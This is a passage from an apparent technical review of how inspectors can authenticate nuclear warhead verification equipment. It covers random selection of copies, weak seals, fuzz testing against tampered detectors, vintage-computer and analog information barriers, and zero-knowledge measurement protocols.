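The inspector could also discover a rigged copy months after accepting the results, because the 2010 paper has the inspector validate its copy at home "at a later date". The parties would need to agree in advance what happens to the results in that case.

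### A flaw in every copy

Random selection gives no protection against a flaw that all the copies share and that dismantling cannot reveal. The inspector will use a flawed copy whichever one it picks, and the copies it takes home will look clean. The flaw might be a circuit hidden inside a chip, such as the "shadow processor" that worried the Russian designers at VNIITF, or a weakness in the design that the inspector's own engineers approved.

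Even a modest chance that the inspector can't detect a flaw can make rigging every copy the host's best strategy. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that the inspector's methods can't reveal a particular flaw in any copy. The host would then succeed 15 percent of the time by rigging all ten copies, compared with about 12 percent by rigging two.

The 2010 paper explains that random selection moves the examination to another time and place without solving the authentication problem, and that its value depends on the inspector's ability to validate a copy completely. The move still helps a good deal, because an inspector at home has no deadline and can destroy a chip to examine it. The paper says complete reverse engineering is possible with enough time and access, which may be optimistic for a modern processor but is plausible for simple parts.

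### Keeping hold of the right copy

Random selection also relies on several chains of custody. The host has to keep track of the copies from certification until the inspection, or it can't be sure that the chosen one is still safe. After choosing, the inspector has to protect the copy for the inspection until the inspection takes place, and the copy for dismantling until it reaches home. The copy for the inspection is harder to protect when it is a large machine in the host's building, far from the border.

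MacArthur and colleagues suggested in 2010 that designers build the system from small modules, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to ship. Their example was a neutron detector made of six separate polyethylene slabs. They argued that size had become a bigger concern than complexity, because an inspector can take even a complicated module home to examine if it is small enough. But modules can also be too small, since people lose track of small objects. Approving the modules separately also leaves their interactions unchecked. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues warn in *Authentication Procedures* (2001) that elements that work correctly alone may not work correctly once connected.

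The inspector's choice may not be as free as it seems. Hauck and colleagues consulted an organisational psychologist and drew on research into stage magic. A magician can "force" a card by hurrying the audience or making one card more noticeable, and people afterwards invent reasons for having chosen it. A host could similarly steer the inspector by setting a tight schedule and making one copy slightly more convenient, for example by giving it the longest power cord. The host could also let the inspector choose freely and then swap the copy during a fire alarm or a birthday party, since people often miss such changes when their attention is elsewhere.

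Steering is especially dangerous when the host has rigged only one copy. Getting the inspector to pick that copy half the time would raise the host's chance of success from 10 to 50 percent, and dismantling the other copies would reveal nothing. Hauck and colleagues recommend that inspectors choose as a group, select all the copies they need before deciding which one to use, and seal each one immediately. They also mention dice, which seem the simplest protection against forcing. Nobody had tested these tricks on arms inspectors, but in England both sides had lost sight of the chosen seals even though nobody was using such tricks.

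The seals may be the weakest part. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner draw on their work at Argonne National Laboratory, where their job was to find ways to defeat security devices. After studying many hundreds of seals, they concluded that most had serious design flaws and were easy to defeat, and that inspectors rarely had the training to notice. They say better seals are possible but would require more time and money. They also doubt that a barrier built and run by the host can ever convince an inspector, and they consider hidden switches a less likely attack than others that designers have neglected.

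Their evidence on seals comes from long practical experience and deserves weight. Their case against information barriers is weaker because it rests on scores they assigned by their own judgement to a checklist of 25 warning signs, such as great enthusiasm among the developers.

MacArthur and colleagues wrote in 2012 that random selection "carried to extremes, can be cumbersome and expensive" and that the trade-off between these burdens and confidence needed more study. Kouzes and colleagues expect costs to rise ever more steeply as the required confidence increases, and confidence never to reach 100 percent. For modest confidence, they suggest selecting individual components during visits. For higher confidence, they suggest also selecting whole systems and adding a full testing programme at the inspector's own site.

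### Testing the copy in use

The inspector can't take apart the copy that measures the warhead, but can ask for functional testing, in which the parties present the system with known sources and check its results. Hauck and colleagues call this the strongest form of authentication, if feasible. Geelhood and colleagues are less confident, because testing alone won't reveal a hidden switch unless the host has to supply the trigger.

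Both judgements are reasonable, because a test's value depends on whether the host can recognise it. As long as the host handles the sources, a functional test is good evidence against faults and poor calibration but weak evidence against cheating.

There are two ways to make tests harder to recognise. One is to replace the source with a pulse generator like the one American laboratories built for the Trilateral Initiative. Kouzes and colleagues suggest playing back pulses recorded from a similar system, which would also let the parties compare two copies on identical data. This method tests everything except the detectors. MacArthur and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody had examined in detail the consequences of using such generators.

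The other is a double-blind procedure, which Hauck and colleagues mention as an idea for further study. The system would encode its results so that neither party knew the outcome of a measurement at the time. A host that couldn't see whether an item had passed would find it harder to know what signal to fake.

### Fuzz testing

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of Wisconsin have developed a test that looks for tampering without opening the device. It adapts fuzzing, a software technique from the late 1980s in which a tester feeds a program random inputs to see whether it crashes. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, apply it to a gamma-ray detector in four steps:

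1. The inspector measures an ordinary radioactive source many times, changing the detector's settings at random before each measurement, and keeps the list of settings secret.
2. The host receives the detector for certification and may tamper with it. The parties then use it for the inspection, and the host returns it.
3. The inspector repeats the measurements with the same settings in the same order.
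4. The inspector compares each new spectrum with the earlier one. A large difference suggests that something in the system has changed.

The software scores each pair of spectra much as TRIS does, but over 1,024 energy channels and without allowances for differences between items. If two spectra differ only by chance, the score should be about 1.

The researchers used a sodium iodide detector, a small Linux computer and a caesium-137 source. They took measurements in series of 100, each lasting 30 seconds. In their first attack, the host secretly removes a tenth of a weapon's material. Malicious code hides the loss by duplicating a tenth of the gamma-ray counts during the inspection, between 2 and 3 pm. The code replaced a function in a standard software library while the measurement program was running, so a hash of the program would not have revealed it.

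The inspector's random settings included the computer's clock, so some tests fell within that hour and set off the attack. Of the 100 comparisons, 38 exceeded the alarm limit of 2, and none did on an untampered system. The second attack added or removed counts to bring the total close to an expected value. With a limit of 4, it caused 70 alarms. The untampered system caused one false alarm, on its first measurement, perhaps because the detector had just started up. The researchers admit they set the limits somewhat ad hoc, partly to allow for temperature changes that shift the spectrum.

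This version of the test needs a baseline recorded before the host had the device. If inspectors later think of a new kind of attack, they can't record the baseline measurements they would need to test for it. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) therefore compares the suspect detector with a "golden copy" that has never left the inspector's laboratory.

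The researchers tested three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, one of them at least 40 years old. Ordinary differences between the detectors raised most scores to between about 3 and 15 without any tampering, so a fixed limit no longer worked. The attack was active only on Sundays and duplicated half of the counts. When the researchers plotted the scores against the pulse width setting, the untampered measurements formed a curve and the attacked ones were clearly above it. Plotting the scores in the order of measurement did not separate the two groups well.

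Li and colleagues judged this by eye and gave no detection rate. Their attack was also much cruder than the earlier one. Under their scoring formula, duplicating a tenth of the counts would raise the score only about a twentieth as much as duplicating half, and normal differences between detectors could easily hide that increase. The experiment shows that two different detectors can be compared, but not yet that the comparison would catch a careful cheat.

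Fuzz testing suits an ordinary detector better than a complete warhead-confirmation system, because it needs adjustable settings and detailed output. A system like TRIS offers few settings, and an information barrier typically releases only one to six bits. Vavrek and colleagues also acknowledge that the test would miss code that acts only when it detects weapons-grade material, unless the inspector tests with plutonium or uranium. They compare such code to the software Volkswagen used to cheat in diesel emissions tests.

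The method could still strengthen random selection. Inspectors could run different random settings on several copies at once to cover more possibilities in the same time. They could also fuzz the copies they take home before dismantling them, with no host present to limit the choice of sources. But if every unit in a batch has the same hidden flaw, a golden copy from that batch would give the same false readings as the suspect detector, and comparing the two would not reveal the flaw.

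## Devices simple enough to inspect part by part

To guard against flaws that every copy shares, some designers have tried to build measuring devices simple enough for both parties to examine every part.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concludes that thirty years of research had not produced an information barrier that satisfied both host and inspector, because the two parties could not trust the electronics that process the data. The host couldn't rule out a side channel, and the inspector couldn't rule out a hidden switch. At Los Alamos in 2000, for example, American officials accepted an information barrier, but the Russian visitors apparently did not.

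Little has changed since. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports in *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023) that the agency in charge of American warheads rated 3G-TRIS at medium maturity, and that agency officials called the technology for protecting secret information "generally still nascent". Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another. There may be no accepted barrier partly because no treaty has required two governments to agree on a design.

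Kütt and Glaser note that most projects aimed for simplicity and few achieved it. The table gives a selection of the processors they compare.

| System | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186, FPGA | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
| Los Alamos system shown in 2000 | Intel 386 and 486 | 25 and 66 MHz | DOS, Windows |
| NG-TRIS | AMD 586, FPGA | 133 MHz | DOS |
| UK–Norway barrier | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
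| IBX | Xilinx Zynq (includes an FPGA) | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

Processors of the early 1990s already had millions of transistors. The UK–Norway barrier used a much simpler chip. But in *Vintage Verification*, slides for a hackers' conference, Kütt and Glaser (2017) object that the chip's design is closed. The chip also has built-in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off and so could retain secrets.

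The Princeton group's first attempt, the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), was even more complex. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, describes the device, which they built around a ready-made circuit board with 512 megabytes of memory for a total of $700. They took 50 one-minute measurements of a cobalt-60 source, which stood in for a genuine warhead, and 50 more with a weak caesium-137 source beside it, which raised the count rate by about 7 percent. The device reliably distinguished the two. However, the manufacturer had not published the board's full design, so the group considered it an interim solution.

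### A home computer as an information barrier

For IBX II, Kütt and Glaser chose an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, of which 1,019 serve only as resistors. The original design documents are not available, but enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit diagram and built a working replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that the 6502 may be the best-understood processor at this level.

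The computer works with a sodium iodide detector, like TRIS, and two expansion cards that the researchers designed. A measurement has five steps:

1. One card supplies high voltage to the detector. The other converts the height of each pulse, which depends on the gamma ray's energy, into one of 256 channel numbers.
2. The processor adds one to the count in that channel. It stops after 262,144 events, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected a metre from a warhead.
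3. As in TRIS, thorium provides a reference for the energy scale, here from welding rods around the detector. The software rescales the spectrum so that the thorium peak falls in channel 226.
4. The software merges the channels into 12 broad energy bins.
5. It compares the bins with those of the template and shows whether the item passes.

The program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. The comparison is a simplified version of the TRIS rule:

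χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

Here *M* is the inspected item's count in a bin, *T* is the template's count in that bin, and Σ means summing over all 12 bins. Suppose the template has 20,000 counts in one bin and the item has 20,600. The difference is 600, its square is 360,000, and dividing by 20,000 gives 18. If the item and the template differed only by chance, the total for all 12 bins would be about 11.

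Kütt and Glaser tested the device with the same kind of sources as before, taking 150 measurements of the "valid" source (cobalt) and 150 of the "invalid" one (cobalt with caesium). The two groups' scores were clearly distinct, and they set the limit between them at 100. They made the template by averaging 150 measurements of the valid source, which removes most of the template's random error. A template made from a single measurement would roughly double a genuine item's typical score, to about 22, still far below the limit.

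The device stops each measurement after the same number of events, so an inspector with a watch can work out how strongly the object radiates. The test could not show this timing side channel, which is like the one VNIITF's designers noticed.

### Why trust an old chip?

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to use vintage hardware. Old processors have thousands or even millions of times less capacity than modern ones, which makes hidden functions hard to add. A manufacturer more than forty years ago is also unlikely to have built in a flaw that would defeat a measuring device nobody had yet designed.

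A device with little capacity can still contain a hidden switch. On a 6502, the instructions to read one memory location, compare it with a chosen value and jump to the "pass" routine take up seven bytes. But an inspector has a good chance of finding those seven bytes in a small program. The whole program has roughly 2,000 instructions, which a person can read in full, and the inspector can compare the processor with a published diagram, transistor by transistor. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that a backdoor in such a chip would be "basically" impossible. That is reasonable for the processor, but the inspector also has to check the program, the memory and the expansion cards.

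The argument from age is attractive because it requires no examination of the circuit, but it covers only parts that really are old. The program and the expansion cards were new, and a rigged card could feed false numbers to a genuine processor. Manufacturers also kept making the 6502, and one of the five examples pictured in the 2017 slides dates from 2012.

The main objection is that a host could substitute a modern copy. The hobby electronics site e-basteln describes an FPGA replacement for a later version of the 6502. It sits on a circuit board the size of the original chip's package, has the same pin layout and runs at 100 MHz, with 64 kilobytes of its own memory. Such a part could run the official program correctly and still have most of its time free for other tasks. This one is visibly a circuit board, but a government could seal a similar chip inside an old-looking package.

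A label is poor evidence of what a package contains. In *Inside a counterfeit 8086 processor*, Shirriff (2020) describes buying what appeared to be an Intel processor from 1978, opening it and finding an unrelated chip. The chip had fewer than 1,000 transistors instead of 29,000, so it could not have worked as that processor. A simple functional test would have exposed it, but a working modern copy would pass the same test.

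In the 2017 slides, Kütt and Glaser list four possible ways to show that a 6502 is genuine, and argue that only one has to work: X-ray imaging, forensic dating of the chip or its package, proof of where it came from, and tests of its logic. Logic tests look the weakest because a modern copy can reproduce the original's behaviour. Imaging looks more promising because the 6502's circuits are about 600 times coarser than those of a 14-nanometre chip.

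However, a forger with a modern factory could reproduce the old pattern at full size and place much smaller circuits among the lines. Scaling the 6502 down to 14 nanometres would shrink the entire chip to about 50 square micrometres. That is smaller than a square with sides of 8 micrometres, the scale of the original's features. An inspector would therefore need images sharp enough to reveal tiny additions as well as confirm the old wiring. Kütt and Glaser still listed methods for checking the chip as future work in 2019.

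They also suggest the inspector could bring the barrier, because a machine this limited would be hard to turn into a spying device. The host would then have to worry about a substituted chip, which might store or transmit secrets. The design's low cost, which Princeton Engineering puts at about $250, would help because the host could keep or destroy each device after use and both parties could take apart plenty of spares. Glaser also challenged other researchers to build something simpler or to defeat the device.

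### A barrier without a processor

Kowitt and colleagues at MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have since built a simpler barrier. They object that a vintage computer still depends on stored software that somebody has to authenticate. Their device has no software and consists of about 500 separate components, mainly resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors, which they describe as centimetre-scale. Many are common types, and an inspector can X-ray them, cut them open or test them electrically against a published circuit diagram.

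The barrier counts in binary, using a counter made of individual transistors instead of a chip, although Kowitt and colleagues describe the barrier as free of digital logic.

They also argue that nobody can currently test the tiny parts of a modern chip individually, which is a little too strong. *LamNI* describes an X-ray instrument at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, that has imaged a 16-nanometre chip in three dimensions at a resolution of about 19 nanometres. But the image covered a square only about 0.05 millimetres across, a tiny fraction of a processor. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that even electron-microscope images of destructively prepared chips can fail to distinguish circuit cells with different functions.

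The analog barrier measures neutrons that pass through the object, rather than the object's own radiation. A generator fires 5,000 short bursts of neutrons per second through the object towards a detector. Faster neutrons have more energy and arrive sooner, so a neutron's arrival time shows its energy. Each isotope absorbs neutrons especially strongly at certain energies, called resonances. Uranium-235 has a resonance at 8.8 electronvolts, and in this setup neutrons of that energy arrived after about 56 microseconds. The more uranium-235 in the beam, the fewer neutrons arrive at that moment.

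A full record of arrival times could reveal secrets about the object. The circuit therefore counts neutrons only during time windows that the parties have agreed:

1. **Timing window.** After each burst, a steady current charges a capacitor, so its voltage rises in proportion to the time elapsed. Two comparators, circuits that switch when a voltage crosses a set level, mark the start and end of the window. If the voltage rose by 0.05 volts per microsecond, for example, levels of 2.7 and 2.9 volts would give a window from 54 to 58 microseconds. The operators set the levels with an oscilloscope, then disconnect it.
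2. **Gated amplifier.** Outside the window, a transistor diverts the detector's pulses to ground. During the window, the amplifier passes them on.
3. **Pulse filter.** The detector also responds to gamma rays. Neutrons produce pulses within a narrow range of heights, so the circuit rejects most pulses outside that range.
4. **Counter.** Each remaining pulse advances a chain of 16 two-state circuits, each with its own LED. The row of lights shows the total in binary, and the operator times the measurement with a stopwatch.

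Only the 15 components of the gated amplifier receive the raw pulses, including those from outside the window. This makes certification much easier for the host, who can concentrate on those 15 parts. The inspector has to check the other parts too, because a rigged part in the timing circuit or the counter could also falsify the result.

This barrier gives the inspector actual counts instead of a red or green light. The counts depend on the amount of uranium-235 in the object, so the team also placed a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam to disguise that amount.

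### Enriched and depleted uranium

The team at the Pacific Northwest laboratory used a 0.7-millimetre foil of highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and a 2-millimetre plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, as the fake. It counted neutrons in a window around the uranium-235 resonance and in a later window where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a resonance. It used the later window to guard against a fake made of something that absorbs neutrons at all energies. The table shows the measurements of 4 September.

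| Target | 54–58 microseconds | 95–105 microseconds | Ratio of count rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 2,321 counts in 4,424 seconds | 3,713 counts in 2,645 seconds | 0.374 |
| Depleted uranium | 1,383 counts in 2,207 seconds | 2,918 counts in 2,243 seconds | 0.482 |

For the enriched foil, the count rate is 0.525 per second in the first window and 1.404 in the second, a ratio of 0.374. After adding two measurements from 2 September, Kowitt and colleagues obtained a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008 for enriched uranium, compared with 0.482 ± 0.016 for depleted uranium. The difference is six standard deviations, which would arise by chance about once in a billion times. A conventional digital instrument gave similar ratios of 0.362 and 0.489.

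The team left out the measurements of 3 September because the neutron generator was unstable. Count rates from identical setups varied by more than 15 percent that day, which distorts the ratio because the operators measure one window after the other. The uncorrected ratios from that day, about 0.39 and 0.45, are only about three standard deviations apart. With all three days pooled, the difference is still more than six standard deviations by counting statistics alone, so the exclusion did not create the result. To correct that day's data, the team had to use a digital instrument of the kind the barrier is meant to replace. A future version could avoid the problem by counting in both windows at once, but it would need more parts.

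The result shows that the circuit can distinguish two simple objects at opposite extremes of enrichment. Kowitt and colleagues had no plutonium to test, and they did not try a fake with the right material in the wrong shape or study how the settings drift over longer periods.

The authentication argument covers only the circuit board, not the detector, the high-voltage supply, the cables or the connection to the neutron generator. That connection looks especially vulnerable, because the circuit relies on the generator's signal for the timing of each burst. Uranium-238 has a deep resonance at about 63 microseconds, so a host that secretly delayed the window by a few microseconds might make depleted uranium look like enriched uranium, even if all 500 components were sound.

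Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also tamper with a component at the factory or during shipping, and they do not define a procedure for certifying the parts. They suggest that the inspecting party supply *n* copies and the host destroy all but two to check for tampering. They say this limits the chance of an undetected substitution to 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 percent with ten copies. However, the formula gives the chance that two rigged copies both survive. A single rigged copy among the ten would survive 20 percent of the time, and one might be enough to leak a secret.

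### Asking a smaller question

These designers made their devices easier to inspect largely by having them measure less. The Los Alamos system of 2000 tested six attributes and needed several computers. IBX II reduces an object to 12 numbers, and the analog barrier reduces it to counts in two windows. Someone has to adjust the analog barrier's circuit by hand to examine another isotope. A cheat also has fewer properties to imitate when the test is narrower. In the uranium test, any object with the right thickness of uranium-235 in the beam could have passed, whatever its shape outside the beam.

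Glaser later helped design a device with an even narrower task. In *The Absent-Minded Inspector*, Lepowsky, Jeon and Glaser (2021) propose that inspectors accept every object the host declares as a warhead without measuring it, and check only that other containers do not hold warheads. Inspectors made the same kind of check with neutron detectors under New START. The new device detects gamma rays, so it can also find uranium. Because declared warheads are not measured, information barriers, "if needed at all, could be relatively simple".

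The prototype contains a Raspberry Pi, a modern computer far more complex than an Apple IIe. Its complexity matters less when there should be no secrets to measure, and both parties can build the same device from commercial parts and compare results. To allow for shielding, the operators first place a caesium source behind the container and measure how much of the source's radiation gets through. The screen then shows one of three results: absence confirmed, inconclusive or anomaly detected. In simulations with about 13 millimetres of lead around the material, the device needed a fraction of a second to detect a kilogram of plutonium and about 17 minutes to detect 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

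The method cannot show whether a declared warhead is real. The host has little reason to declare fakes under a treaty that limits the total number of warheads, because each fake counts toward the limit. But under a treaty that requires dismantlement, the host could hand over fakes and keep the real warheads, so inspectors would still need a way to confirm that a warhead is present.

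## Measurements that never record the secret

Even the simplest information barrier collects secret data and then has to prevent it from leaking. In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid collecting it in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography and explained the idea with marbles.

Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a new large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them to check that the buckets match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals. If each bag held 37 marbles and each bucket 612, Bob counts 649 in both buckets. He knows that the bags were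 equal, but he can't work out the 37 because he never saw the 612. If the bags held 37 and 30, Alice could hide the difference by rigging one pair of buckets with 612 and 619, but Bob would leave that pair unchecked only one time in ten.

### Adding the complement

The same three researchers developed the idea in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a set of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host privately preloads each detector with a number that, added to the count expected from a genuine warhead, equals the count the detector would record with no object in the beam. That total is 100 in the invented example below.

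| Detector | Preload | Genuine object adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 50 | 120 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine object gives 100 at every detector, which the inspector could have predicted without putting an object in the beam. The fake lets too many neutrons through to the second detector.

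Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, stress that the random variation in real counts must not carry information either. A random count that averages 100 typically varies by its square root, 10. If the host could load exactly 70 counts into the second detector every time, the total would vary only by the square root of the other 30, or about 5. An inspector who saw many totals could then work out the 30. The host therefore creates the preload with neutrons too, so that the preload also varies randomly and the total varies just as an open-beam count would.

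### The inspector's choice

The host could still preload the detectors with the complement of a fake, so that the fake gives flat counts. To prevent this, the host has to supply a preloaded set of detectors for every object, including a reference item that the inspector already trusts, and the inspector randomly assigns the sets to the objects. A host with one fake and one reference item needs a different preload for each, and a random assignment gives each object its intended set only half the time. Otherwise, both objects give uneven counts.

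If each round uses new preloads and a new random choice, a cheating host escapes detection through *k* rounds with probability (1/2)^*k*. Detector noise raises this slightly, to (1/2 + β/2)^*k*, where β is the probability that a wrong pairing passes by chance.

| Rounds | Cheat survives, no noise | Cheat survives, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.0% |
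| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Glaser (2015) likewise puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

With more objects, each round is a stronger test. Philippe and colleagues consider nine identical fakes and one reference item. Nine preloads match the fakes, so the host needs the one honest preload to be paired with the reference item, which happens one time in ten. With β = 0.1, the host escapes detection with probability 1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10, or 19 percent. A second round reduces this to about 4 percent.

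A host that cheats also risks revealing its own secrets, because uneven counts contain information about the objects. Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent.

### Steel and aluminium cubes

Philippe and colleagues tested the physics at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of 5-centimetre steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood. A generator sent 14-million-electronvolt (MeV) neutrons through the cubes to a row of seven glass tubes, each filled with a gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can make a droplet it strikes boil into a visible bubble. The bubble stays in place, so bubbles from successive exposures accumulate in the tube without any electronics. About ten minutes under pressure turns them back into droplets.

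The agreed total was about 1,200 bubbles per tube. Because bubbles hide one another in a crowded tube, the team added the counts from ten exposures of about 120 bubbles each. They scored each tube's difference from the agreed total as in a template comparison, then added the seven scores. The sum should be about 7 for a genuine object.

| Object under the hood | Score | Chance of a genuine object scoring this high |
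|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference item | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Practically zero |
| Aluminium cube in place of a steel one | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The system recognised the genuine pattern and clearly rejected three of the fakes. The aluminium substitution was borderline. It would have passed if the parties had set the limit at about 18.5, which one genuine object in a hundred would exceed. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter limit or repeated tests for such cases.

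All the preloads were complements of the reference item, so the experiment did not test the inspector's random choice. It also used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no plutonium or uranium. The tubes needed no electronics, but a commercial instrument photographed them and software counted the bubbles. The team checked the software by counting bubbles on large prints.

### A foil of undisclosed thickness

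Neutrons of 14 MeV pass through different heavy metals in much the same way. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) warn in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* that a host could therefore replace a weapons-grade plutonium pit, undetected, with one of reactor-grade plutonium or depleted uranium. The Princeton group proposes additional measurements at other neutron energies, and researchers at MIT developed a method that identifies isotopes directly.

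One verification method sends a beam of gamma rays through the warhead and onto a foil that contains some of the same isotopes. Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at its own precise energies and then re-emits them, a process called nuclear resonance fluorescence. The more uranium-238 the warhead contains, for example, the fewer gamma rays at that isotope's energies reach the foil, and the more weakly the foil re-emits them. Detectors record the radiation from the foil, while lead shielding blocks radiation coming directly from the warhead.

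The host keeps the foil's composition secret. Suppose the foil alone would produce 200 counts at one uranium energy, and the warhead lets through half of the gamma rays at that energy, so the detectors record 100 counts. A foil that produces 125 counts and a warhead that lets through 80 percent would give the same result, so the inspector can't work out how much uranium the warhead contains. But if the host replaces all the uranium with lead, which does not absorb at that energy in this way, the count with the first foil rises from 100 to 200. The inspector can detect the change by measuring a reference item with the same foil, which the host and inspector keep in joint custody between measurements.

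In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) tested the technique on plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. In the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost the same mass per unit area. Each measurement took about an hour.

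The three all-lead fakes differed from the genuine objects by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 standard deviations. A fake with half its uranium replaced by lead differed by 4.6. When the team measured a genuine object again the next day, it differed by 1.7, mainly because the beam had changed. An alarm limit of three standard deviations would have classified every object correctly. A limit of five, which Vavrek and colleagues suggest for parties that want very few false alarms, would have passed the half-lead fake.

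Real warheads are thicker, and the isotopes in their fuel give weaker signals, so measuring them with the same equipment would take several orders of magnitude longer. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a $5 million facility with a much stronger beam and 30 detectors instead of three could measure one uranium design from one angle in 15 to 20 minutes. Their most difficult plutonium design would take about five hours, so the "less than an hour" in their conclusion does not hold for every warhead.

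The method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the whole spectrum. Uranium-238 produces several peaks, and an inspector might be able to solve for the uranium's thickness by writing an equation for each peak. To prevent this, the host can put extra plates of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so the inspector can learn at most the combined thickness of the warhead and plates. The team left these plates out of the experiment to keep the beam strong.

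Hecla and Danagoulian propose a different way to hide the shape while still testing the isotopes. The host lines up the pit with a block of the inverse shape, so that every ray crosses the same total thickness of material. The test uses a beam of slow neutrons and relies on the same resonances as the analog barrier. The researchers simulated the system but did not build it. In the simulations, 100,000 neutrons were enough to distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium.

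### What the inspector still cannot examine

Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia, objects that the preloaded detectors themselves contain a secret. A preload is a negative of the warhead's image, so the inspector may not examine a loaded detector. In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (2015), Marleau points out that the host owns the preload, the measurement and the result, and asks how the inspector can know that a relevant measurement took place. He says in R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) that when the inspector loses control of so much of the process, "it becomes difficult to trust its authenticity".

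A host could cheat by using tubes that no longer respond to neutrons and filling them all to the agreed total in advance. Every object would then look genuine, whichever preload the inspector chose. The Princeton protocol has a good defence against this. After the count, the inspector selects some of the tubes, which the parties clear and expose to the beam again. A dead tube would fail this test. Both parties also measure the beam with their own instruments, and the inspector can take spare tubes home.

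Even so, the protocol lets the inspector count bubbles in the used tubes but not measure the radioactivity that neutrons have induced in them, presumably because it could reveal how much of the total came from the preload. Marleau's objection therefore still holds in a weaker form, because the inspector can check that the detectors work only in ways the host permits.

A Sandia panel that reviewed the 2014 proposal raised wider doubts. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues conclude that the analogy with cryptography "breaks down quickly". Computers can exchange mathematical challenges in seconds, while a radiation measurement may take tens of minutes or hours. The panel considers it inconceivable to take many more than tens of measurements per object.

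Five or ten rounds would probably be enough to deter most hosts, so the need for repetition does not by itself make the protocol impractical. False alarms are a more serious problem. In cryptography, a wrong answer proves that someone is cheating, but a genuine warhead can fail a measurement by chance. If a genuine warhead has a 1 percent chance of failing each test, an honest host has almost a 10 percent chance of at least one failure in ten tests.

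A failed test can also leak secrets. If the object is slightly out of line with the preload, its edges appear in the counts. If the beam never switches on, the inspector sees the entire preload. Even errors too small to notice in one measurement could add up over many. The risk of leaks makes the equipment harder to authenticate, because the obvious way to show that it rejects fakes is to measure one, which would expose part of the preload. The panel suggested mixing the counts from all the detectors so that nobody knows which detector each count came from, but it had not established whether the mixed counts would be safe. If the host could instead check the result first and withhold it, the inspector's random choice would lose much of its value.

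Like any template method, the protocol does not establish that the first reference item is genuine. The panel notes that a set of empty containers would also give flat results. The Princeton protocol also requires a trusted item at every inspection, with an unbroken chain of custody between inspections, whereas TRIS needs its reference item only once, to record a template.

The panel still considered the inspector's last-minute choice valuable. It works with any type of detector and lets the inspector rely less on examining the equipment.

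### CONFIDANTE

Marleau and his colleagues designed CONFIDANTE to compare two objects directly, without a preload. A neutron detector sits inside a rotating mask, with one object on each side. Wherever one half of the mask has an opening, the other half is solid at the corresponding point. As the mask turns, the neutron count from each object rises and falls, but the counts from two identical objects always add up to the same total. At one angle they might contribute 70 and 30 counts, and at the next 45 and 55. If the second object had a different shape, it might contribute 62 counts instead of 55 at the second angle, raising the total from 100 to 107.

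In the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (2025), which describes a gamma-ray version of CONFIDANTE, Marleau argues that the Princeton and MIT methods replace a digital information barrier with a physical one, since the inspector has to stay away from the preloads or the foils. Nobody loads secret information into CONFIDANTE, so inspectors can open it and examine the detector, mask and electronics. An inspection would then continue as follows:

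1. The inspectors choose a distance and mask position for a neutron source and check that the detector gives the expected count.
2. The hosts place two declared warheads on either side of the device. The inspectors set a minimum and a maximum count.
3. The hosts turn the mask to a position of their choice, and the inspectors start the counter. They see only whether the count goes outside the limits.
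4. The parties repeat the measurement at other mask positions.

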